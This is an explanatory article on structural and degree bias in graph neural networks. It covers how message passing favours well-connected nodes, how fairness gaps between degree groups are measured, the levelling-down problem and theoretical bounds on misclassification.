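# Structural bias in graph neural networks: how a node's neighbourhood affects the quality of its predictions

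## Graph neural networks and bias that comes from the network itself

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another, people who follow one another or products that shoppers buy together. It uses both an item's own description and the descriptions of the items around it to make a prediction about that item. The survey *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists drug discovery, fraud detection and recommendation among the uses. Some items have many links and others have almost none, so the model has more information about some items than others. Items with little information around them often get worse predictions. This disparity is called structural bias, and it can arise even in data that record no personal traits, such as gender or race.

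### Graphs, labels and the two prediction tasks

A graph consists of nodes (the items) and edges (the links between them). In Cora, a citation network long used as a test case, the 2,708 nodes are documents and the 5,429 edges are citations. Each node has features, which in Cora are 1,433 numbers that indicate which words occur in the document. Each node also has a label, its class, which in Cora is one of seven topics.

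A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of edges it has. A hop is one step along an edge, and a node's r-hop neighbourhood contains every node within r hops of it. "Low-degree" and "high-degree" are relative to other nodes in the same graph, since five edges may be few in one network and many in another.

Most work on GNNs concerns either node classification or link prediction. Node classification means predicting a node's label, such as a paper's topic. Link prediction means predicting whether an edge exists or will exist between two nodes. Systems that suggest new contacts or products can use link prediction directly.

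Both tasks are easier when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, and heterophily is their tendency to differ in class. Many older methods assume homophily. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) calls this the cluster assumption and notes that using the graph makes it possible to learn from very few labels. The assumption does not always hold. Two of the eight test networks in Subramonian, Kang and Sun's *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) are heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, where the task is to predict how much traffic a page gets. A page's neighbours are a poor guide to its traffic, so having more of them need not help.

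Labels are usually scarce because someone has to assign them. The standard response is semi-supervised learning, in which the model has the whole graph during training but only a few of the labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, set a pattern that many later experiments follow. They gave their model every edge, every node's features, including those of the test nodes, and 20 labels per class. This meant 140 labelled nodes in Cora, about 5% of the total, and 60 of the 19,717 nodes in Pubmed, a larger citation network with three classes, or about 0.3%. The training error includes only the labelled nodes, but unlabelled nodes still affect the result because the model uses their features to make predictions for nearby labelled nodes.

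### How message passing works

A GNN computes a representation of each node, meaning a list of numbers from which it then makes its prediction. At the start, the representation is just the node's features. The model then updates it in rounds, and in each round every node combines its neighbours' current representations with its own. This is message passing, or neighbourhood aggregation. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) supplied the general framework and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. For node i in round l, a common version is

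$$h_i^{(l)} = \sigma\left(W_1^{(l)}\, h_i^{(l-1)} + W_2^{(l)} \sum_{j \in N(i)} P_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of node i after round l, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The model learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ in training and uses the same ones for every node. The function σ is simple and non-linear, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Subramonian and colleagues analyse a version with one more term, which feeds the node's original features back in at every round.

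Each round is one layer of the network and extends a node's reach by one hop, so a model with k layers draws on the k-hop neighbourhood. The models are usually shallow. Kipf and Welling used two layers in their main experiments, and so did Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. That paper introduced GraphSAGE, which can also handle nodes absent from the training graph.

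$P_{ij}$ is the weight that node i gives to neighbour j, and the matrix of these weights is the graph filter. Three filters are common.

Plain averaging sets $P_{ij} = 1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node i. If a node has four neighbours, each gets a weight of a quarter. A random walk at node i would step to each neighbour with these same probabilities, so Subramonian and colleagues call this the random-walk filter. One variant of GraphSAGE averages this way, but over a random sample of neighbours instead of all of them.

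Symmetric normalisation sets $P_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, so a message from a hub gets less weight than a message from a node with few links. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses this rule after adding an edge from every node to itself. The weights on a node's incoming messages do not generally sum to one. If its neighbours all have about the same degree, the sum grows roughly as the square root of the node's own degree.

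The third choice is attention, in which the model learns the weights. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score $e_{ij}$ from the representations of the two nodes and turn the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

In their experiments, $N(i)$ includes node $i$ itself. Attention lets a node use its neighbours' content to give more weight to an informative neighbour than to an uninformative one, which neither fixed rule can do.

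These older designs are still the usual points of comparison. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve methods on 25 datasets, and its three supervised GNNs are the GCN, the graph attention network and GraphSAGE.

### Two nodes with one neighbour each

A node's position in the network can alone determine what information a model has about it. For example, suppose nodes u and w both have degree 1. The neighbour of u is a hub with six neighbours, including u, while the neighbour of w has only two, including w.

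In the first round, u receives the hub's features and w receives its neighbour's features, so each has information from one other node. But in the same round, the hub combines the features of its six neighbours, while w's neighbour combines the features of two.

In the second round, u receives the hub's updated representation, which now carries the features of the hub and its five other neighbours. So u has information from six other nodes. Node w receives a representation that carries the features of its neighbour and one node beyond it, so w has information from two other nodes.

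Part of what a node gets back is also redundant, because it includes the node's own features. Under plain averaging, u's features make up one sixth of the average the hub formed in round one, and the corresponding share for w is one half.

Changing the filter does not close the gap, because the filter only weights the sources that a node's edges provide. Without self-edges, symmetric normalisation gives the hub's message to u a weight of $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, and the message to w a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. Attention makes little difference when a node has only one neighbour.

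Node u is also more likely than w to have a labelled node within reach. In Cora, 5.2% of nodes are labelled. If labels fell at random at that rate, the chance of finding at least one would be about 27% among the six nodes within u's reach and about 10% among the two within w's reach.

The prediction for u may not improve, since the hub's other neighbours might belong to different classes and make it less accurate. But ordinary degree doesn't reflect how well connected a node's neighbours are, so Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023), in *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, use a "generalized degree", which counts the walks of a given length that start at a node.

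### Structural bias and bias from sensitive attributes

Structural bias is a systematic difference in predictions, or in their quality, that comes from a node's position in the graph. Degree bias is structural bias that depends on a node's degree, and it usually disadvantages low-degree nodes. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) says that nodes should ideally get similar utility, such as classification accuracy, whatever their degree. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, call this ideal structural fairness and distinguish it from group fairness, which compares people by a recorded trait.

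The term "structural bias" does not have a settled meaning. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses it for structural differences between sensitive groups. By that definition, a graph without a sensitive attribute could not have any structural bias, though it could have a great deal in the sense used here.

Bias from sensitive attributes is the more familiar problem, and GNNs can make it worse. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, sampled 67,797 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, and trained models to predict their field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. About 95% of the edges joined users from the same region, so message passing mostly combined each user's information with that of others from their own region. The rate of positive predictions differed between the two regions by 3.8 percentage points for a neural network that ignored the graph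 and by 9.9 points for a GCN. The GCN also had the larger gap on their other two datasets.

Deleting the sensitive attribute does not fully remove even this kind of bias, because other features are correlated with it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, found that discrimination persisted after they masked the sensitive feature. Message passing made the problem worse because some features that had shown little correlation with the sensitive one became strongly correlated with it after a few rounds. On a benchmark dataset called German, a GCN with all its features had a gap of 35.2 points between groups. Masking the four features most correlated with the sensitive attribute before message passing cut the gap to 11.4 points, while masking the four most correlated with it after message passing cut the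 gap to 8.3.

Deleting a feature does not address the source of structural bias. Suppose the features of u and w include gender, and an engineer removes that column for every node. After two rounds, u still has information from six other nodes and w from two. Removing every other column would not change those counts, because they depend only on the edges. The equivalent step would be to delete the edges, but they are the reason for using a GNN. On the Pokec sample, Dai and Wang's network that did not use the graph reached 65.3% accuracy, while the GCN reached 70.2%.

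Liu and colleagues doubt that sampling the same number of neighbours for every node is enough, though it seems a gentler fix. They argue that a node's features may themselves correlate with its neighbourhood and that sampling discards information.

The two kinds of bias can occur together, as when members of a minority have fewer recorded connections. The same edges can also contribute to both. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) flags an edge as prone to bias when it links two nodes with the same sensitive attribute and is placed to spread their shared signal widely, for example at a high-degree node. Measuring the two separately, as Guo and colleagues do, still makes sense because a model could treat men and women alike but make poor predictions for poorly connected people of both sexes.

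### Who may lose by it

Subramonian and colleagues name several groups that less accurate predictions could harm. Researchers whose papers are rarely cited may have their contributions overlooked if a model assigns the papers to the wrong topic. Junior researchers could be harmed when a model is used to identify suitable collaborators. The list also includes makers of new or niche products in online shops and people who write short or standalone websites.

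Liu and colleagues are concerned more with favourable outcomes than with accuracy. Newcomers to a social network have had little time to build connections, so a model that relies on connections may rate them below established members of equal ability. The paper's example is a network of NBA players, in which a player with more followers may command a higher salary than one of comparable skill. This case is less clear-cut than a misfiled paper, because if popularity does raise pay, a model that predicts a higher salary for the popular player is correct. Whether it is also unfair depends on whether fairness means equal accuracy or equal treatment of equal merit. Both sets of examples are arguments about what could happen when people act on such predictions, and do not document harm.

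The number of nodes at risk depends on how degree is distributed. Kipf and Welling note that social networks, citation networks and knowledge graphs have very wide degree distributions. Subramonian and colleagues add that many social networks follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to k raised to a negative power. One reason is that nodes with more links tend to attract more new ones. For example, a paper that starts with more citations may go on to gain more than an equally good paper on the same topic. As a result, a few nodes have very many links while most have few.

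Most nodes therefore have few edges. If the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to $k^{-2.5}$, an exponent chosen for illustration, about 75% of nodes have one edge and another 13% have two. The average degree is higher than most nodes' degree because a few hubs raise it. In a graph of 100 nodes and 200 edges, the average degree is 4, as in Cora. If five hubs have 40 edges each, the other 95 nodes have about two each.

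## How structural bias is measured, and what each measure counts as unfair

Measuring structural bias requires deciding how to describe a node's position and what should be equal between nodes in different positions. Researchers usually describe position by degree, but they differ more over what should be equal. Some compare how often a model predicts each class, some how often it is right, and some how large its errors are. A model can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another. The first can count a model as unfair even when it makes no mistakes, because nodes in different positions may truly belong to each class at different rates.

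### Generalized degree

Nodes u and w, with one neighbour each, have the same ordinary degree. To tell such nodes apart, Liu and colleagues define the r-hop generalized degree of a node v as

$$\deg_r(v) = [A^r \mathbf{1}]_v$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of $A^r$ in row i and column j is the number of r-step walks from node i to node j. Multiplying $A^r$ by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up each row, so $\deg_r(v)$ is the number of r-step walks that start at v.

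At r = 1 this is the ordinary degree. At r = 2 it is the sum of the neighbours' degrees. That sum is 6 for u, whose only neighbour is a hub with six neighbours, and 2 for w.

These figures count two-step walks, though they happen to equal the number of other nodes within two hops of u and w. Five of u's six walks end at the hub's other neighbours, and the sixth returns to u. None ends at the hub, which is one step away. The totals match only because u and w have a single neighbour each. In a triangle of three linked nodes, each node has four two-step walks but only two other nodes within two hops.

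The choice of r affects which nodes count as well connected. Suppose the hub's six neighbours have no other links. At r = 1 the hub scores 6 and u scores 1. At r = 2 both score 6, since each of the hub's two-step walks goes out to a neighbour and back. Liu and colleagues use r = 1 by default and go no further than r = 2, because most GNNs have few layers.

Other measures describe position by how close nodes are to each other rather than by degree. The label proximity score adds up a node's closeness to all the labelled nodes. K-hop fairness, a measure for link prediction, applies to pairs of nodes a given number of hops apart.

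### Gaps in predictions, accuracy and loss

Liu and colleagues rank the test nodes by generalized degree and compare the bottom 20%, $G_0$, with the top 20%, $G_1$. Their degree statistical parity gap is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DSP}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \Big|\, P(\hat{y}_v = y \mid v \in G_0) - P(\hat{y}_v = y \mid v \in G_1) \,\Big|$$

where $Y$ is the set of classes and $\hat{y}_v$ is the class that the model predicts for node v. For each class, the formula takes the difference between the shares of low-degree and high-degree nodes that the model puts in that class, and ignores the sign. It then averages over the classes. The nodes' true classes do not appear in it.

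The degree equal opportunity gap brings in the true class, $y_v$:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{DEO}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \Big|\, P(\hat{y}_v = y \mid y_v = y, v \in G_0) - P(\hat{y}_v = y \mid y_v = y, v \in G_1) \,\Big|$$

Each comparison includes only nodes whose true class is y, so the gap is the average difference in recall, the share of a class's members that the model classifies correctly.

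Both formulas adapt older measures of fairness between groups such as men and women. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi point out in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) that statistical parity has a counterpart in American hiring practice. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another.

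The number of classes limits how large the parity gap can be. Within each group, the shares of nodes predicted to be in each class add up to one, so the differences between two groups add up to at most two, and their average over the $|Y|$ classes is at most $2/|Y|$. This maximum is 100 percentage points with two classes and 40 with five. Liu and colleagues measured a parity gap of 44.6 points for a GCN on EMNLP, a network of conference papers with two classes, and 9.7 points on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages with five. The gap on Chameleon is about 24% of its maximum, compared with 44.6% on EMNLP, so the two results are closer on this scale than in raw points. The equal opportunity gap can reach 100 points with any number of classes.

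Guo and colleagues compare accuracy directly. Their head–tail gap is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{head}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{tail}}$$

where the head is the top 20% of test nodes by degree and the tail is the bottom 20%. A positive gap means that the model is more accurate on high-degree nodes, and a negative gap means the reverse. The parity and equal opportunity gaps lose this information, since they would be the same if the two groups changed places. For studies with more than two groups, Luo and colleagues list two similar measures, the difference between the most and least accurate groups and the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.

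Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *RAWLSGCN*, do without a low-degree and a high-degree group. They put all nodes with the same degree k together, average the model's loss over them, and take the variance of these averages:

$$\mathrm{AvgCE}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(v) \mid d_v = k\big], \qquad \mathrm{Bias} = \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathrm{AvgCE}(k)\big)$$

$\mathrm{CE}(v)$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the node's true class. It is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and 0.51 for a probability of 0.6. Kang and colleagues use loss as a proxy for accuracy because accuracy does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, as GNN training requires.

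Measuring loss instead of accuracy can lead to different conclusions about bias. Suppose a model classifies every node correctly, but gives the true class a probability of 0.6 at low degrees and 0.99 at high degrees. The head–tail gap in accuracy is zero, but the variance in loss is not. A model that has learned nothing and gives every class the same probability for every node has zero variance, because every node has the same loss. The formula also gives each degree equal weight however many nodes have it, so a few hubs with unusual degrees can have a large effect on the result.

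### How the choice of groups changes the result

Kang and colleagues argue that no clear threshold separates low-degree from high-degree nodes, and that a badly chosen one can hide poor predictions for low-degree nodes. If the low-degree group is too broad, it includes fairly well-connected nodes whose good predictions raise the group's average and mask the poor results of nodes with very few edges. Liu and colleagues see drawbacks in making a separate group for each degree instead. Some groups would have too few nodes to give reliable figures, and nodes with almost the same degree would fall into different groups.

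Liu and colleagues also repeated their main tests with r = 2 and with groups of 30%. The table gives their results on Chameleon, in percentage points, for a GCN and for FairWalk, an older method that steers random walks through the graph to reduce bias from a sensitive attribute. They treated degree as the sensitive attribute.

| Groups compared | Parity gap, GCN | Parity gap, FairWalk | Equal opportunity gap, GCN | Equal opportunity gap, FairWalk |
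|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, top and bottom 20% | 9.7 | 8.2 | 36.1 | 22.9 |
| r = 2, top and bottom 20% | 6.0 | 10.4 | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| r = 1, top and bottom 30% | 6.0 | 8.2 | 18.0 | 16.7 |

The rows differ only in the grouping. FairWalk is fairer than the GCN by the parity gap with the default groups, but less fair with either alternative. Widening the groups from 20% to 30% halves the GCN's equal opportunity gap here, but raises it from 34.1 to 37.9 points on EMNLP.

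Chance accounts for part of these figures. The Chameleon test set has about 455 nodes, so each 20% group has about 91, or 18 per class if the classes are evenly spread. The formulas use absolute differences, so random differences add to the gap instead of cancelling out. A model with 62% recall for every class in both groups, and independent errors, would still have an average equal opportunity gap of about 13 points. A model with no real disparity would have an average parity gap of about 5 points. The GCN's equal opportunity gap of 36 points is far above what chance would produce, but its parity gaps of 6 points are close to it.

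Extreme groups show the largest contrasts, but 20% groups leave out the middle 60% of nodes. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) therefore adds a test with 30% groups to find out whether its correction also works for nodes with less extreme degrees.

### A perfect classifier with a 20-point gap

A classifier can have a large parity gap but no equal opportunity gap. Suppose a graph has two classes, A and B, and that 30 of 100 low-degree nodes and 50 of 100 high-degree nodes belong to A. A perfect classifier puts 30% of the low-degree nodes and 50% of the high-degree nodes in A, a difference of 20 percentage points. The difference for B is also 20 points, so the parity gap is 20 points. The classifier correctly labels every member of both classes in both groups, so its equal opportunity gap is zero.

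A model has to make at least 20 errors to close the parity gap. The table shows three ways to do this, along with a model that puts every node in A. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy, low-degree | Accuracy, high-degree | Head–tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Moves 20 low-degree nodes from B to A | 0 | 14 | 80 | 100 | +20 |
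| Moves 20 high-degree nodes from A to B | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Moves 10 low-degree nodes to A and 10 high-degree nodes to B | 0 | 17 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Puts every node in A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | +20 |

If the model closes the gap by changing its predictions for low-degree nodes, all the errors fall on the group the measure is supposed to protect. If it splits the errors evenly between high-degree and low-degree nodes, the head–tail gap stays at zero even though predictions for both groups are less accurate than before.

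The model that puts every node in A has no gap by either of Liu and colleagues' measures, but it is useless. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) makes the same point about fairness measures in general. It points out that a model satisfies parity whenever it gives a positive decision to the same fraction of each group, even if that fraction is everyone or no one. Neither gap means much unless it is reported with the accuracy for each group.

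### Whether degree is evidence or an unearned advantage

The example assumes that the true classes are a fair standard, but Liu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They describe links as social capital, which established nodes keep gaining without doing more to earn it.

The labels in their experiments are page traffic and citation counts, which they regard as benefits that degree tends to bias. Suppose the high-degree nodes in the example are more often in class A, "highly cited", because their authors were already well known. An equal opportunity gap of zero then means only that the model reproduces this advantage. Requiring parity removes the advantage from the predictions, so on this view the 20 predictions counted as errors are corrections.

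Liu and colleagues aim for similar outcomes for individuals of comparable competence, but the parity formula does not include competence. It serves this goal only if low-degree and high-degree nodes are equally competent on average, and even then it does not ensure that the model picks the right nodes within each group.

Hertweck and colleagues examine when such an assumption would justify parity. Building on work by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, they distinguish between people's innate potential, the abilities they develop, and what a decision-maker can measure. Groups with equal abilities can look unequal because the measurements are biased. Groups with equal potential can develop unequal abilities because of their circumstances, which they call "life's bias". A natural rule would be to enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements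 are biased or the circumstances were unjust.

In a citation network, measurement bias would mean that citation counts understate the quality of papers with few links. Life's bias would mean that those papers are weaker because their authors had less funding or worse supervision. Either could be true, and some papers may also have few links because other researchers found little use for them.

Degree can also be legitimate evidence about the outcome, as with the popular basketball player. Links can bring readers to a Wikipedia page, so someone forecasting its traffic has no reason to ignore them. In Cora, where the classes are topics, it is hard to see whom parity would help. If papers on one topic tend to have more citations, parity would require the model to assign some papers to the wrong topic.

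Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule, using two invented cases. In one, every group has the same innate risk of a severe congenital disorder, but discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its children develop the disorder. A perfectly accurate test decides who receives a treatment that cures the disorder but causes migraines. The disadvantaged group receives the treatment more often, which violates parity. Because the group's higher risk results from injustice, parity should apply under the rule. But each patient already gets the right treatment, so any change to achieve parity would harm someone without helping anyone.

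In the other case, drones rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs. Sending drones where they will save the most lives might give people in the city group ten times the chance of rescue. No one has treated the suburban group unjustly, but Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, because everyone needs rescue equally and no one deserves to die for living in a thinly populated area. They admit that this case is less secure than the medical one, and they would accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

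The drone case resembles degree bias because the disadvantage comes from how many others are nearby, not from any personal trait. The two cases suggest that the choice of measure should depend on what the prediction is for. When people are best served by a correct answer, as with a medical test or a paper's topic, the accuracy gap matters and a parity gap may be harmless. The argument for parity is stronger when a model is used to distribute something scarce that people need or deserve equally, such as rescue or visibility to employers.

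### Helping the worst-served nodes

Kang and colleagues take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's difference principle concerns the basic institutions of a society, and permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members. Kang and colleagues apply it by analogy to a GCN, with groups of nodes in place of social groups and predictive accuracy in place of welfare. They write it as

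$$\min_\theta \ \mathrm{Var}\big(\{U(D_i, \theta) \mid i = 1, \dots, h\}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \operatorname*{argmin}_\theta J(D, Y, \theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, $U(D_i, \theta)$ is the accuracy on group i, $J$ is the training loss, $D$ is the whole dataset and, in this formula, $Y$ is the model's output. Among the models that minimise the loss, the best is the one whose accuracy varies least between groups.

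Reducing the variance is a different aim from helping the worst-off group. Suppose one model is 60% accurate on both low-degree and high-degree nodes, and another is 65% accurate on low-degree nodes and 90% on high-degree nodes. The second model is better for the worst-off nodes, but the first has lower variance. In theory, the requirement to minimise the loss would rule out a needlessly inaccurate model, but the reported bias score is the variance alone.

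Kang and colleagues justify the change by arguing that all groups perform equally once Rawls's principle is satisfied. That follows only if the accuracy of the worst-off group can keep rising until it catches up. If low-degree nodes have too little information around them, their accuracy may stop rising before it reaches that of other nodes. The remaining gap is then acceptable under the principle, as long as closing it would not help the low-degree nodes.

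The accuracy of the worst-served group is a measure closer to the original aim. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes it as one way to apply the "maximin" rule (make the minimum as large as possible). The models above score 60 and 65 on this measure, so the one with the wider gap scores higher.

### Levelling down

A developer can close a gap between degree groups by improving predictions for low-degree nodes or by worsening them for high-degree nodes, and none of the gap measures distinguishes between the two. Philosophers raise the same problem in the levelling-down objection to equality, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) attributes to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. If equality is all that matters, a change that harms the better-off and helps no one counts as an improvement, which most people find hard to accept.

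Kang and colleagues' experiments show that a model can score well on a variance measure of bias and still predict poorly. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products, DEMO-Net, which learns separate parameters for nodes of different degrees, had a bias score of 0.243, compared with 0.646 for an ordinary GCN. But DEMO-Net's accuracy was 39.9%, about half the GCN's 79.6%. On the citation network Cora-ML, DEMO-Net had less than half the GCN's bias score, but its accuracy was 61.6% against 80.1%. Overall accuracy does not show how the lowest-degree nodes fared, so DEMO-Net may have helped some of them, but these results show that a low bias score does not mean a model works well for most nodes.

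Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is a normal result of how developers build fair models. Developers usually maximise accuracy subject to equality between groups. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least sure of, since many of those would have been wrong anyway. Raising a disadvantaged group all the way to the level of the advantaged one would mean changing predictions the model is more sure of, which would reduce accuracy further. So the method raises one group part of the way and lowers the other to meet it.

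Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall between groups but lowered average recall in every group. Readers often cannot tell when this has happened, because researchers tend to report the difference between groups and not each group's performance.

Evidence also comes from a deployed system, though it concerns demographic groups rather than degree. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic differences between the people eligible for certain advertisements and those who saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real advertisements for opportunities. The system reduced the variance that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. The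 settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

One reply from defenders of equality is that most egalitarians also care about welfare. They can therefore agree that levelling down makes things more equal and still reject it as worse overall. This answers the philosophical objection but does not help a researcher who measures only the gap in prediction quality.

Another reply is that taking something from the better-off is sometimes justified. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this when an entrenched advantage keeps others from getting a scarce good. Their example is college athletics, where few colleges could afford to fund every team as generously as the leading men's teams. They do not think this justification applies to accuracy in cancer screening, because finding one patient's cancer does not make it harder to find another's.

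In node classification, assigning a famous paper to the wrong topic does not help classify an obscure one, so limited resources cannot justify lowering accuracy for high-degree nodes. In a list of ten recommended products, however, a new product can appear only if another drops out. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the levelling down (worse results for the better-served group) that limited resources make unavoidable from the levelling down that a fairness method adds.

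A third response is to change the measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach at least a set level of, for example, recall or positive decisions. Making a group worse off never helps meet such a requirement. They tested these constraints on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, where an ordinary model makes positive decisions less often for women than for men. A standard parity method raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. With minimum rate constraints, raising the minimum increased the rate for women until it matched the rate for men, and then increased both. Models that level up in this way were typically less accurate overall, at a given level of equality, than models that also level down.

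A fairness rule can combine a minimum with equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proposes a baseline for each group that its outcomes may not fall below, so that only improvements can narrow the gap between groups. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* warns that if a rule requires equal shares of each group to be above a threshold, a developer can still comply by lowering the share in every group.

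Minimum rates are harder to apply to degree bias than to the examples in this literature. In those examples, a developer can raise a group's rate of positive decisions by relaxing the cutoff for that group, which also raises recall for the positive class. But no cutoff will make predictions accurate for a node whose features and neighbours provide too little information about its class. Levelling up for such nodes requires more information or a model that makes better use of the information available.

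## What proofs show about degree and error

Improving predictions for low-degree nodes depends on knowing why they are worse. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on degree bias in node classification, all of which cite an influential 2020 study by Tang and colleagues. The papers offered eleven explanations, often without testing them rigorously. Subramonian and colleagues then derived an upper bound on the probability that a node is misclassified. This bound tends to be lower for nodes with many neighbours, but it does not prove that low-degree nodes are misclassified more often. Proofs for simpler random graphs do show this, but only when enough neighbours share the node's class.

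### Eleven explanations

The table lists the explanations and the number of papers that proposed each. Some papers proposed more than one.

| Explanation | Papers |
|---|---|
| The neighbourhoods of low-degree nodes hold too little information or too much noise | 21 |
| High-degree nodes dominate training because they exchange messages with more nodes | 7 |
| High-degree nodes gain influence over other nodes as the model gets deeper | 5 |
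| Labelled nodes, if chosen at random, are more likely to influence predictions for high-degree nodes | 3 |
| Representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around their class centre, or are easier to separate by class | 3 |
| High-degree nodes have more neighbours of their own class | 2 |
| Models do not always give nodes of different degrees distinct representations | 1 |
| The low-degree nodes used in training are unevenly spread across classes | 1 |
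| High-degree nodes are more likely to have labels | 1 |
| Representations of high-degree nodes vary more | 1 |
| Sampling picks low-degree nodes more often | 1 |

Some of these ideas conflict. If the representations of high-degree nodes cluster more tightly, they cannot also vary more, at least in the same model. The papers also differ on whether the problem arises during training or at prediction. A high count shows that an idea is popular but doesn't establish that it is right. Subramonian and colleagues add that they probably missed some papers and that authors may have changed their minds since publishing.

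Only three of the 38 papers had a theory that explicitly tied a node's degree to its error. One introduced DEMO-Net, the model with separate parameters for nodes of different degrees. The other two are *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) and Li, Mei and Ma's *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Most other proofs in this literature concern quantities other than error, such as how much a high-degree node influences the model's parameters.

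### From a score to a bound on error

Subramonian and colleagues treat the graph and the labels as fixed and the features as random. Each node's features come independently from a distribution that depends only on the node's class. For node i, the model computes a score $Z_{i,c}$ for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. If c is the true class and c′ is a wrong one, the wrong class leads by

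$$m_i = Z_{i,c'} - Z_{i,c}$$

The model scores the wrong class higher than the correct one when $m_i$ is positive. The proof requires that $m_i$ is negative on average, so that the model would be right about node i if its features were typical. An error then happens only when random variation raises $m_i$ above zero.

Cantelli's inequality limits how often this can happen. For any random variable $X$ with a finite variance, and any $t > 0$,

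$$P(X - \mathbb{E}[X] \geq t) \leq \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + t^2}$$

To reach zero, $m_i$ must rise above its average by $-\mathbb{E}[m_i]$. Putting this in for $t$ gives

$$P(m_i > 0) \leq \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(m_i) + \mathbb{E}[m_i]^2} = \frac{1}{1 + R_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m_i]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(m_i)}$$

$R_i$ is large when the node's average position is far from the boundary between the two classes and its scores vary little. If $m_i$ averages −2 with a variance of 1, $R_i$ is 4 and the chance of error is at most 0.2. If the variance is 4 instead, $R_i$ is 1 and the bound rises to 0.5.

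The first theorem applies to any classifier, including one that ignores the graph. It covers one wrong class at a time, so in a network with seven classes, the bound on the total chance of error is the sum of six terms, one for each wrong class.

### Prediction homogeneity and collision probability

To bring in the graph, Subramonian and colleagues simplify the GNN by removing the non-linear function between its layers. The scores of a model with L layers are then a sum over distances:

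$$Z = \sum_{l=0}^{L} P^l X W^{(l)}$$

Here $X$ holds the features of all nodes, $P$ is the graph filter and $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights for information from l hops away. Under plain averaging, the entry of $P^l$ in row i and column j is the probability that a random walk of l steps from node i ends at node j. A node where these walks often end therefore has a large effect on i's scores.

The average of $m_i$ depends on what the authors call prediction homogeneity:

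$$\beta_i^{(l)} = \sum_j (P^l)_{ij}\; \mathbb{E}\big[x_j^\top w^{(l)}\big]$$

where $x_j$ is the features of node j and $w^{(l)}$ is the difference between the model's weights for the wrong class and the true one. To calculate it, take a random walk of l steps from i, note the class of the node where it ends, and find how far the wrong class would lead given typical features for that class. Prediction homogeneity is the average over all such walks. It is strongly negative when most of the nodes around i have features that point to i's true class.

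The variance depends on the collision probability:

$$\alpha_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \big[(P^l)_{ij}\big]^2$$

This is the chance that two independent walks of l steps from i end at the same node. A low value means that node i draws on many different nodes, so unusual features at any one of them have less effect.

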